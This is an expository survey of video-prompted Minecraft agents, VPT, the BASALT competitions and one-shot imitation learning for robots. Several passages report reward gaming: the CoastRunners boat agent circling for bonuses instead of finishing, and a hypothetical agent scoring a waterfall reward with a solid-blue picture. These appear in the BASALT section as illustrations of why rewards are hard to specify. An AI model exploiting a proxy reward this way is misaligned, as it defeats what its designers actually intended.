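# Giving a Minecraft agent a task with a short video demonstration

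## Showing an agent a task instead of scoring it

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up, carry and stack cube-shaped blocks in a large, randomly generated landscape. Players choose their own aims, from chopping wood to building a castle, and that variety has made the game a common testing ground for agents, which are programs that repeatedly take in a situation and choose an action. Someone has to tell the agent which task to do. They can write a scoring rule that rewards progress on the task, give an instruction in words, or play the game for a few seconds and give the agent a screen recording.

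*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent of the same name that takes its instructions from video. One of its tasks is to build a snow golem, a living snowman that appears when a player stacks two blocks of snow and sets a carved pumpkin on top. The researchers asked three people to record each task twice, picked the most fitting of the six recordings, and kept its first 128 frames. Then they put the agent on a grassy plain with snow blocks and pumpkins in its inventory bar and gave it the clip. The agent succeeded if it placed two snow blocks and a pumpkin in the right order and a golem appeared. The clip came from a different biome (a type of terrain, such as forest or desert), so its scenery did not match the agent's surroundings, and repeating the recorded movements one by one would not reliably have produced a golem.

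The recording is called a reference clip, or video prompt. The intent is what the person supplying the clip wants done, and the clip always shows more than that. The golem clip also shows a particular landscape, how the player moved the camera and which slot the snow came from. The agent has to build the golem and disregard the rest, but nothing in the frames marks which parts are intended.

### What the agent sees and does

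The interface comes from *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022). Their agent played through the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a person, partly so that recordings of human play would match what the agent meets in the game. They shrank the simulator's image from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which they could still make out the menus. GROOT gets 224 by 224 pixels, plus a night-vision effect that brightens dark scenes. The agent gets only this picture, which includes the health bar, the row of items at the bottom, the player's hand and, when a menu is open, a mouse cursor. The simulator also keeps a list of what the agent is carrying, but only for the experimenters' records.

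The agent chooses which keys and mouse buttons to press and how far to move the mouse 20 times a second. Baker and colleagues divided mouse movement into 11 steps along each axis, finer for small movements, which makes 121 possible moves. They also excluded key combinations that cancel each other, such as forward with back, which leaves 27 × 10 × 16 × 2 + 1 = 8,641 combinations, counting whether the mouse moves at all (both papers print 8,461, apparently with two digits swapped). At 20 frames a second, GROOT's 128 frames last 6.4 seconds. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023), the other main video-prompted agent, uses clips of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

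A trajectory is a recorded sequence of frames together with the actions taken. The policy is the learned function $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the frames $o_1$ to $o_t$ that the agent has seen.

A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries things out, and training adjusts its policy to raise the expected total score, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the golem, the rule would be easy to write: one point when a golem appears. But the agent would have to make a golem by chance before it had any reward to learn from. Even collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row when the agent is already facing the tree. An agent that presses the attack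 button at random half the time has a one in $2^{60}$ chance of doing that, or about one in a billion billion. For other tasks, the rule itself is hard to write. Baker and colleagues give building a house as an example, and the BASALT competitions used Minecraft tasks that have no reward function.

Goal conditioning gives the policy a goal $g$ as an extra input, so the policy becomes $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t, g)$ and a single network can do different things in the same situation. The goal can be a task number, a sentence, a picture or a clip. An encoder network turns a clip's frames into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training should place the embeddings of similar tasks close together. The set of all possible goal embeddings is the goal space. Cai and colleagues want the goal space to cover the common behaviours widely and to describe a task without unnecessary information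 about the state of the world. An ideal embedding of the golem clip would encode the two snow blocks, the pumpkin and their order, but not the biome.

### Three uses of a demonstration

People have taught machines by demonstration for decades, and most of that work uses the demonstration in a different way from GROOT.

The most direct way to use demonstrations is as training data for one task. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation. Baker and colleagues paid players to build a basic house in ten minutes, collected about 420 hours of attempts for about $8,000, and trained an existing Minecraft policy further on the recordings. The new policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the old one and went on to make wooden and stone tools, though any shelters it built were rudimentary. The extra training took only about six hours on 16 graphics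 processors, but a different task would need its own recordings and training.

A demonstration can also be used to infer a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and an agent can then train on it. Baker and colleagues review some loosely related methods. In 2018 Peng and colleagues tracked body positions in videos and trained agents by reinforcement learning to match them. A 2016 method called GAIL trains a policy towards behaviour that is indistinguishable from the demonstrations. With these methods, people don't have to write a reward function by hand, but the agent generally still has to practise in the environment, so it again has to find the right actions by chance.

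GROOT and STEVE-1 take the demonstration as an input that specifies the task while the agent is running, after training has ended and the network's weights are fixed. CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models*, which documents an open implementation by the team that made GROOT, includes a sample program a few lines long. The program loads the trained policy, starts a world in a forest, attaches the location of the reference clip to the first observation, and requests 1,200 actions in a row, which is a minute of play. The user can set a different task by pointing the program to a different file.

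A demonstration does not replace training data. GROOT's policy is trained by behaviour cloning on about 2,000 hours of human play, and its ability to turn the camera or place a block must come from that training, since the clip changes no weights. However, the clip has to do more than retrieve a stored routine, because building tasks are rare or absent in those recordings, according to Cai and colleagues.

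Cai and colleagues argue for clips over sentences mainly because gameplay video needs no annotation. To learn from language, a policy needs a huge number of trajectories paired with text that someone has written to describe the play in full detail. A clip can also show how to do a task, while a picture of the result, such as a finished house, leaves that out. But someone must record or find a clip for every new task, and the researchers concede that a sentence is the more natural instruction for common jobs such as collecting wood.

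### Video PreTraining

STEVE-1 and GROOT both build on Video PreTraining (VPT), the 2022 project that the interface comes from. VPT began with the problem that the web has an enormous amount of Minecraft footage, but without the record of key presses that behaviour cloning requires. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording labelled play on the same scale would have cost millions of dollars.

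So they bought a little of it. They hired freelance players (the "contractors") at $20 an hour to play a modified version of the game that logged every key press and mouse movement alongside the video. For much of the project the only instruction was to play survival mode, in which players start with nothing and gather what they need, as they normally would. Some sessions asked for as much wood as possible. With 1,962 hours of these recordings the team trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action a player took from the frames before and after it. This network takes in 128 frames at a time and outputs an action for each, and the team kept only the middle 64 outputs, where there is footage on both sides. On contractor play held back from training it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. (Cai and colleagues credit it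 with over 95% accuracy, a figure that does not match these.)

An inverse dynamics model can learn to label actions from 2,000 hours of play, too little for cloning a good policy directly, because it can use the frames that follow each action. If a frame shows a player standing in front of a tree and cracks spread over the trunk in the next few frames, the player was holding down the attack button. A cloned policy must predict the action from past frames alone, and the answer depends on whether the player wants wood or is walking past. OpenAI writes that cloning "requires inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it". Baker and colleagues found the inverse dynamics model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. They thought that 100 hours of play, costing about $2,000, would probably have been enough for most of their results.

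The rest is scale. Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. The team filtered out footage with channel logos, pictures of the player's face or the wrong game mode, and about 70,000 hours remained. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with actions, and the team cloned a policy with half a billion parameters from the result by minimising

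$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $p_{\text{IDM}}$ for the inverse dynamics model. The labels draw on the video all the way to its last frame $T$, while the policy has to predict them from the frames up to $t$. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

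The resulting policy chopped trees, turned logs into planks, swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It was much less productive than the contractors, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour to their 5.44. It also couldn't be given a goal, because its only input is past frames. Baker and colleagues write that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". Given a field, some snow blocks and some pumpkins, it would do whatever its training made likely after frames like those, whether or not that meant building a golem. More cloning can specialise it, as with the houses, and so can reinforcement learning, which the team used to make a version that sometimes crafts a diamond pickaxe. However, each of these methods produces a policy for one purpose.

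The VPT team also tried to add instructions. About 17,000 hours of the web video had captions of what the player was saying, and players often announce their plans. The team fine-tuned a smaller VPT model on this video with the captions as an extra input, then tested seven sentences for 1,000 five-minute episodes each. The sentence "I'm going to explore" made the agent travel farther, and sentences about seeds, wood or dirt made it collect more of the item named. But the team could not get it to pick flowers or hunt. When they gave it the materials for a stone pickaxe and asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway, as most players would at that point in the game. They judged the steering too weak for practical use.

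Video prompts fill this gap, and the two agents reuse different parts of VPT. Lifshitz and colleagues fine-tuned VPT's trained weights so that the policy accepts a goal embedding along with the frames. Cai and colleagues kept the interface, the contractor recordings and part of the network design, but trained GROOT from scratch. They give the size of those recordings as both about 2,000 hours and 1.6 billion frames, but 2,000 hours at 20 frames a second is only 144 million frames. The figure in hours fits OpenAI's account of the same data.

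## Minecraft tasks without a reward function: the BASALT competitions

A program can't check whether a waterfall is beautiful the way it can check whether a snow golem has appeared. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest made up of tasks like making a beautiful waterfall. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and MineRL is the software that lets programs play Minecraft. In the waterfall task, the agent starts in the mountains with water and a few tools. It has to make a beautiful waterfall, then move to a spot with a good view and take a picture. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever is on the agent's screen when it ends the episode.

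### Writing a reward for a waterfall

Suppose someone tries to write a reward for this task anyway. A reasonable attempt might score each episode as

$$R = b + \frac{\min(h, 20)}{20} + w,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the agent emptied its bucket and 0 if it didn't, $h$ is the number of blocks the water falls, and $w$ is the share of the final picture that shows water. Together these ask for a waterfall that is tall and in the picture. An agent could get close to the full 3 points by emptying the bucket over a 20-block cliff, climbing down and ending the episode with its head in the stream. The picture would be solid blue.

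The designer could then require the agent to stand at least ten blocks from the waterfall. The agent could do that and photograph a lake instead. Counting only water from the bucket would rule out the lake, but a waterfall in a muddy pit would still score as well as one in a mountain valley. The designer can keep adding rules, but nothing in the game's records corresponds to "beautiful" or "scenic".

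Shah and colleagues give an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to raise its score by circling forever to collect bonus items and never finished the race. They argue that a reward function is only evidence of what the designer wants and may be wrong, but that training uses it as a definitive specification of what to do in every situation, including ones the designer never thought about.

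The BASALT organizers chose Minecraft because many other games make the goal obvious. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play as intended soon dies, so agents trained only to seek novelty get high scores without ever seeing the score. In Minecraft, an agent asked to make a waterfall can wander around a mountain for five minutes without making one, and nothing happens to it.

### VPT's diamond agent

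Some Minecraft tasks break down into steps that a program can score. Baker and colleagues wrote a reward by hand for making a diamond pickaxe, which takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. The reward covered everything a player has to gather or craft on the way. The agent got an eighth of a point per log for up to eight logs, one point for a crafting table, four for an iron pickaxe and eight for each diamond pickaxe. They ran reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, starting from a pretrained VPT policy that they had fine-tuned on footage of the early game.

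The agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and crafted the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal and the same ten minutes managed 57%, 15% and 12%. A policy that started from random weights earned almost nothing from the same reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The reward therefore worked for a policy that could already play, but it didn't quite capture what its designers intended. They had included coal and torches because a person would burn the coal to smelt iron and put up the torches for light, but the trained agent rarely did either.

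Cai and colleagues report that the agent lost most of its abilities outside the route to diamonds in the process, and that it first looked for trees wherever they put it. In their comparison across a range of tasks, human judges ranked it last, below even the original pretrained policy. The ranking is weaker evidence than the behaviour they describe, because the 95% ranges of those two ratings overlap and no VPT policy could take instructions. Baker and colleagues knew that reinforcement learning could erase skills, so they penalised the policy for drifting away from its pretrained version. Without the penalty, the agent got no further than crafting tables. But they gradually reduced the penalty during training so that the reward would eventually outweigh it.

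Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined the same agent in *Interpretability in Action*. It normally walks to the nearest tree and chops four logs. When they gave it enough logs at the start, it once opened its inventory, picked the logs up, dropped them and went off to find a tree. They needed over 500 more episodes to see this again, and in most of them the agent used the logs, so the habit isn't quite as rigid as Cai and colleagues' description suggests. They also fenced a villager in brown clothes into one spot under some leaves. In roughly 30% of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk. Jucys and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up was contrived, because villagers who were free to move ran away and the agent lost interest.

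### Four tasks in plain English

BASALT ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Entrants got a short description of each task in English and a version of the game that returned no reward. Besides the waterfall, there were three tasks:

- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down to one.
- Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it.
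- Build a new house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, and then show it off by turning slowly so that the walls and roof are visible.

In the two village tasks, the agent also had to avoid harming the village. Under the 2022 instructions, harm includes damaging houses or farms, attacking villagers and taking animals out of existing pens. To write a reward function, a programmer would have to turn all of this into rules, along with the phrases "suitable place" and "in the style of".

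The organisers also supplied demonstrations, recorded as frames paired with actions. In 2021 there were only 40 to 80 per task, and some of the players hadn't finished the task, according to *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), a thesis by a member of that year's winning team. By 2022 there were thousands, and OpenAI had released VPT. As a result, teams now started with a policy that could already get around the world and had to adapt it to the tasks, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023). In both years the organisers provided a plain behaviour-cloning agent as a baseline, which in 2022 was VPT with further cloning on the demonstrations.

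People did the scoring. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world and picked the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses to match online players, turned thousands of these choices into a rating $x$ for each agent on each task. The organisers rescaled the ratings as

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating on that task and $\sigma$ is the spread of the ratings, and averaged the results over the four tasks. Zero therefore means average for the group. The floor of 1 under the fraction keeps tiny differences from deciding a task on which every agent performs about equally badly. A score says nothing about how often an agent succeeded, and scores from different years aren't comparable.

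### How the winners did it

Team KAIROS won in 2021 with an average of 0.67, against −0.21 for the baseline. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes its entry as a mixture of learning and engineering. The team trained a network on about 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise scenes such as caves, mountains and water. A hand-written program then used the network's output to switch between scripted routines and a movement policy cloned from the demonstrations. For example, when the network gave a high probability that the agent was inside a cave, a script ended the episode. Almost all of the team's lead came from the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81, while its scores on the other three tasks were close to the baseline.

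The runner-up, obsidian, averaged 0.61 with much less engineering. It used the same algorithm for every task, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but trained separately on each. Its policy had a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode there.

NotYourRL came third with 0.55, after trying to learn the missing reward function. Its reward model learned from pairs of clips with one marked as better. For lack of time, the team used a program to mark human play as better than the agent's, the agent's play as better than random play, and later clips as better than earlier ones. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. A model can distinguish human play from a program's without knowing much about the task,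 so the high accuracy didn't mean that it had learned the task.

Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might well change the order of the top three. They saw little progress on the house-building task. Even on the cave-finding task, which they had meant to be easy, the best agents did far worse than people.

In 2022 they could put a number on the gap, because two expert players recorded the same tasks in the same worlds. Milani and colleagues give these scores:

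| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

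GoUp scored about one point above the baseline and about 1.4 below the weaker human. The team noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a target and then doing something there. It adapted VPT for the walking and trained image recognisers to find the targets, using 10,000 labelled pictures for caves and 4,000 for animals. Hand-written scripts did much of the rest, including building the house's pillars, walls and doors. These scripts explain GoUp's large lead on the house task, where nobody had made much progress the year before.

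The third-placed team, voggite, improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare actions, such as emptying a bucket, which plain cloning tends to neglect among thousands of frames of walking. The team also wrote rules for what the agent should do after these actions. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that covers the entry, describes the waterfall rule: once the agent has used its bucket, it turns 180 degrees, walks backwards for five seconds and stops, so a timer determines its scenic viewpoint.

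KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method that learned a reward from people's comparisons of the agent's own videos, which was much closer to what the organisers had hoped for. It averaged −0.36, slightly below the cloning baseline, but still won a research prize. Milani and colleagues use it to illustrate a problem with their contest, which was meant to encourage learning from people but allowed any method, so scripts could take first place. They concluded that agents had improved since 2021 and now differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. They advised future organisers to supply a wider range of starting programs.

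### The BEDD dataset

The organisers later released the demonstrations and the judgements together. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 13,928 videos with 26 million pairs of images and actions, or 361 hours of play. The competition report gives over 600 hours for the 2022 demonstrations, but at 20 frames a second, 26 million frames fit the lower figure. Players take one minute on average to find a cave and six and a half to build a house. The dataset lists an episode as a success if the player ended it without dying or running out of time. 95% of the episodes meet this criterion, but nobody checked each one to see whether the player had completed the task.

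The other half of BEDD consists of 3,049 comparisons between 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the cloning baseline, the random agent and two humans, who also co-wrote the paper. Judges spent 273 hours on the comparisons. They explained each choice in writing and answered separate questions, such as which player seemed more human or took the better picture. A researcher can have a new agent compared with recordings of these players without repeating the old comparisons.

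GoUp's agent produced waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but in answer to separate questions, judges rated it well below them on everything else, including the choice of location and the picture. A reward of one point per waterfall would have missed these differences and scored the agent almost as high as a person. Milani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no agent had yet matched human performance on the BASALT tasks.

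### Copying the most similar moment

UniTeam's second-placed agent got its task from recordings that it consulted while it played, so it is the closest of these entries to an agent with a video prompt. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold et al., 2022) treats the task as a search problem, in which the agent finds the recorded moment most like the present one and does what the player did next.

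They start by running the demonstrations through VPT and storing the list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes for each frame just before it chooses an action. Because VPT remembers the last 128 frames, these numbers reflect the recent past as well as the current picture. Each list goes into the database with the action that the player took. During play, the agent computes the same kind of list $z_t$ for its own situation and looks for the stored list $z'_s$ with the smallest distance

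$$d(z_t, z'_s) = \sum_{i=1}^{1024} \left| z_{t,i} - z'_{s,i} \right|.$$

It then copies the player's actions from frame $s$ onwards, one per step. After $k$ steps it compares $z_{t+k}$ with $z'_{s+k}$ to check whether its situation still resembles the recording. The agent searches again if the distance has grown too much since the last search, or after 128 steps on the same recording. No network weights change at any point.

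*Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version on the cave task with 100 demonstrations. Preparing the database took 32 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning VPT on the same recordings took 108 to 212 minutes, depending on model size. An attempt counted as successful if an image classifier detected a cave for five seconds in a row. The search method succeeded in 43.3% of attempts and the three fine-tuned VPT models in 28.3%, 33.4% and 23.5%. The imitation method GAIL, trained on the same recordings, never succeeded.

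The size of the advantage is unclear. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, had reported 40% for search on the same task and 15%, 25% and 30% for the fine-tuned models. Search did better than the fine-tuned models in both papers, but the smallest model's result nearly doubled between the papers and the largest model's fell. The 2023 paper also covers fights with spiders and zombies, with 100 new recordings for each, and only the search agent won any of them. It did about as well as the fine-tuned models or slightly worse at gathering logs and seeds.

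In the videos, the fine-tuned models often began the search for a cave by chopping down a tree, which Malato and colleagues attribute to earlier training and too few demonstrations of the new task. The search agent stuck to the task better, but it sometimes walked up to a cave, turned away, and came back after another search. The researchers suspect that monsters in some of the recorded caves influenced which moments it copied. The agent's goal is implicit in the choice of recordings, and it follows whichever one looks most like its current situation. It has no separate representation of the goal to keep it heading for the cave.

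### A new agent for every task

The rules required each team to train a separate agent for each task, and allowed the 2022 finalists up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback to retrain all four agents. For a fifth task, GoUp would need new labelled pictures and new scripts, and voggite would need another trained policy and perhaps a new rule for what to do after the key action. Even obsidian, which used a general algorithm, would have to train again.

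UniTeam's method avoids the retraining, and its user can change the task by swapping the recordings. But its published tests used 100 demonstrations per task. If its database held only the snow golem clip, the agent would have just 128 frames to choose from, all in a landscape unlike the one around it. The method would also need the player's key presses for each frame, which a screen recording doesn't contain.

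## One-shot imitation: the demonstration as an input

An agent given a video prompt has to work out what to do from a single recording, sometimes for a task it was never trained on. Robotics researchers call this problem one-shot imitation, and the methods they developed between 2017 and 2022 are the background to GROOT.

### Two demonstrations of the same task

Ordinary behaviour cloning uses demonstrations only during training. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a policy that receives a demonstration as an input, next to its current observation. Each training example uses two demonstrations of the same task. The policy gets the whole of one demonstration, $d$, and a single moment from the other, $d'$, and it has to predict the action taken at that moment. When the actions are discrete, training minimises

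$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{d,\,d'\sim \mathbb{D}(t)}\sum_{(o,a)\in d'} -\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,d),$$

where $t$ is a task and $\mathbb{D}(t)$ the collection of its demonstrations. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the user supplies one demonstration of a new task.

The second demonstration is meant to keep the policy from copying the first. Suppose the task is to put block A on block B, and A starts on the left in $d$ but on the right in $d'$. A policy that had stored the arm's movements from $d$ would reach left and get the prediction wrong. The useful information in $d$ is what also holds in $d'$, in this case that A goes on B, so nobody has to specify that the starting positions are irrelevant.

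Duan and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that stacks lettered blocks. Each layout of towers counts as a separate task, so "ab cd" (A on B, and C on D) is one task and a single tower of four is another. The policy didn't have to interpret images, because its observations were the exact positions of the blocks and whether the gripper was open. A scripted program produced 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 training layouts. The researchers then tried 43 new layouts, 100 times each, with a new starting arrangement and a new demonstration every time. These are the success rates on the new layouts:

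| Stacking moves needed | Scripted program | Policy given the whole demonstration | Policy given only the final layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 36.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |

Up to six moves, the policy was about as good as the program that had produced its training data. When it failed, it had usually mishandled a block. On eight-move tasks, 62% of attempts ended with a mistake such as knocking a block off the table, and only 2% ended in the wrong layout. (The second figure may be a little low, since an attempt that ended early had no chance to go wrong later.)

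The final layout is enough to identify the task, yet the policy that saw only that layout did clearly worse on tasks of five and six moves. Duan and colleagues suggest that it struggled to work out which block to stack first. This supports using a clip instead of a picture of the result, but in a simpler test they found that seeing only the end worked better. A dot had to travel to one of ten landmarks. A network that saw only the end of the demonstration always succeeded, while two networks that saw the whole path succeeded 86% and 51% of the time. The path held nothing useful beyond its endpoint, and these two networks overfitted to the path.

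The paper claims that demonstrations can "unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task", although its conclusion proposes using several demonstrations when one leaves the objective unclear. Block stacking hardly tests this claim, because every task is a layout of towers. The policy never has to work out what kind of result the demonstrator wants, whereas it would with the golem clip.

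### From block positions to raw video

A year later, *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Yu, Finn and colleagues, 2018) replaced the block positions with a video of a person doing the task. Such a video shows a human arm and contains no robot actions. The paper again used training pairs, but each pair now consisted of a human video $d^h$ and a robot demonstration $d^r$ of the same task.

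Their method uses the video to adjust the policy's weights slightly before the robot moves:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\psi(\theta, d^h).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights after training, $\phi$ for the adjusted weights and $\alpha$ for the step size. The loss would normally measure how badly the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, but the video doesn't record them, so the researchers trained a small network, with weights $\psi$, to serve as the loss $\mathcal{L}_\psi$. It takes the policy's internal activations over several frames and outputs a single number. During training, they tuned $\theta$ and $\psi$ together so that the adjusted policy would predict the actions in the paired robot demonstration.

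The training data included 2,941 robot demonstrations and as many human videos, covering hundreds of objects. With new objects and a new demonstrator, a PR2 robot put the object it was holding into the right container 93.8% of the time, pushed the right object 88.9% of the time, and picked up an object and placed it correctly 80.0% of the time. The researchers also adapted Duan's approach to video, using a recurrent network that took the human video directly as input. It succeeded 33.3% of the time at placing, 33.3% at pushing, and 5.6% at picking up and placing. The placing task had three containers, so a robot that chose at random and never missed would also have scored about 33%. Yu and colleagues think the network needed more data to infer the task.

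The researchers say that the robot could handle new objects, but that they had not shown it could learn a new motion from one video. Its earlier training had already covered pushing, for example, so the video mainly had to convey which object to push.

### BC-Z: human video against language

Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022), in *BC-Z*, tried the same idea on a larger scale and compared human videos with written instructions. They collected 25,877 robot demonstrations of 100 tasks over 125 hours of robot time, and 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks. An encoder turns the sentence or video into an embedding of 512 numbers, and a policy chooses actions from the camera image and that embedding.

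The researchers used an existing pretrained text encoder for sentences. They trained the video encoder by passing a human video through it and having the policy predict the actions in a robot demonstration of the same task. With this training alone, the encoder overfitted to the objects visible at the start of each video and generalised poorly to new tasks. The researchers therefore added a second training objective, which pulled each video's embedding towards the embedding of the sentence that described its task.

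They then tested the robot on tasks that it had no demonstrations for. In the video condition, it received the average embedding of a few human videos, so this was strictly a few-shot test. The last two rows below average the paper's results for individual tasks:

| | Written instruction | Human video |
|---|---|---|
| 21 training tasks | 40% | 24% |
| All held-out tasks | 32% | 4% |
| 4 held-out tasks within one set of objects | 48% | 19% |
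| 24 held-out tasks that mix two sets of objects | 29% | 2% |

(The paper gives the number of held-out tasks as both 28 and 29. Its results cover 28, the number that also appears in Google Research's *Can Robots Follow Instructions for New Tasks?*.)

With written instructions, the robot did nearly as well on new tasks as on old ones. It usually moved towards the right objects and then failed in the last centimetre, for instance by not closing the gripper. With videos, it succeeded less often even on the training tasks, where it already knew the movements and only the recordings were new. Jang and colleagues conclude that inferring a task from video is much harder, particularly when the task is new.

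The comparison favours language in some ways. The sentence encoder had learned from a large amount of text before the project began, while the video encoder had to learn what tasks have in common from 100 examples. The instructions were also short phrases such as "place sponge in tray", which name only the action and the objects. Videos did better in one case, where the robot had to wipe a tray with a sponge among four or five distracting objects. It succeeded in 28% of attempts with videos and in none with the sentence.

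### Latent plans from unlabelled play

All of these methods require someone to sort the recordings by task. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*. They recorded people doing whatever they liked with a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons. For training, they took random windows of about a second from these recordings and treated the last state in each window as the goal the person was trying to reach.

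This creates a difficulty, because people reach the same state in different ways. Someone can open a drawer by gripping the handle from above or from below, and a policy that knows only the goal receives conflicting examples. Lynch and colleagues therefore gave the policy a second input, a list of numbers $z$ that they call a latent plan and that is meant to capture how the person did it. One encoder computes a distribution over plans, $q(z\mid\tau)$, from the whole window $\tau$. Another guesses the plan from the start state $s_c$ and the goal state $s_g$ alone, giving $p(z\mid s_c,s_g)$. Training minimises

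$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,s_g,z) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_c,s_g)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the length of the window. The first part is behaviour cloning with the plan as an extra input. The second, the KL term, measures how far the two distributions differ and so penalises plans that the second encoder couldn't have guessed. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. If it is too strong, the policy can end up ignoring the plan altogether, which researchers call posterior collapse.

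The researchers compared one policy trained on play with 18 separate policies, each cloned from 100 demonstrations of a single task. When all received exact object positions, the play policy averaged 85.5% success across the 18 tasks and the specialists 70.3%. The play policy had more data, up to about seven hours against an hour and a half, but it reached 71.8% with only 30 minutes of play. Play also covered about four times as many of the possible situations as the demonstrations did in the same recording time. However, all the tests used the same desk and objects as the play recordings.

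The encoder that processes whole windows put drawer movements in one region of its embedding space and button presses in another, although nobody had labelled either. Lynch and colleagues discarded this encoder after training and specified each task by its goal state, but they mention in a footnote that the encoder could in principle be used to imitate a full sequence. GROOT does something close to this in Minecraft. It encodes the frames of a recording and trains the policy to reproduce the actions from that recording.

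### What pairing adds

Lynch and colleagues' method in effect uses the same recording for both $d$ and $d'$ in Duan's formula. This makes data easier to collect, but training no longer pushes the model to ignore any details of the demonstration. If the plan encoded the arm's exact path, the policy would predict the actions very well, because those actions produced that path. The KL term limits how much information the plan carries, but it doesn't separate the person's purpose from the details of the movement.

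Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *GROOT-2* that this happened in Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around. GROOT, which learns from recordings alone, completed the task in a reference video in 8% of attempts. It copied the arm's path and ignored the blocks' colours and shapes. Its successor, GROOT-2, reached 76% after training on recordings, half of which had written descriptions. Descriptions can help in a similar way to pairs, because two recordings with the same description may differ in everything except the task.

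A policy trained on pairs learns to ignore only the differences those pairs contain. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues filmed the human demonstrations in another room with a phone camera, on ten different table surfaces. When a new video showed one of those surfaces, the robot went for the wrong object in 1 of 33 attempts. With two surfaces that weren't in the training videos, it did so in 9 of 66.

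### A robot result from 2026

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a single human video. The team reduced the effort of pairing by starting with robot recordings, which existing datasets already group by task. This let them form pairs from 193,462 recordings of 229 tasks without filming anyone. They then needed only 5,847 human videos, each matched with robot recordings of the same task.

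People and robots work at different speeds, so the video and the robot's attempt reach the same stage of the task at different times. HOST first estimates how far the robot has got through the demonstrated task. It then predicts what the robot's own cameras should show after the next part, and derives the actions that would lead there, much as an inverse dynamics model infers actions from frames. Its weights don't change when it receives a new video.

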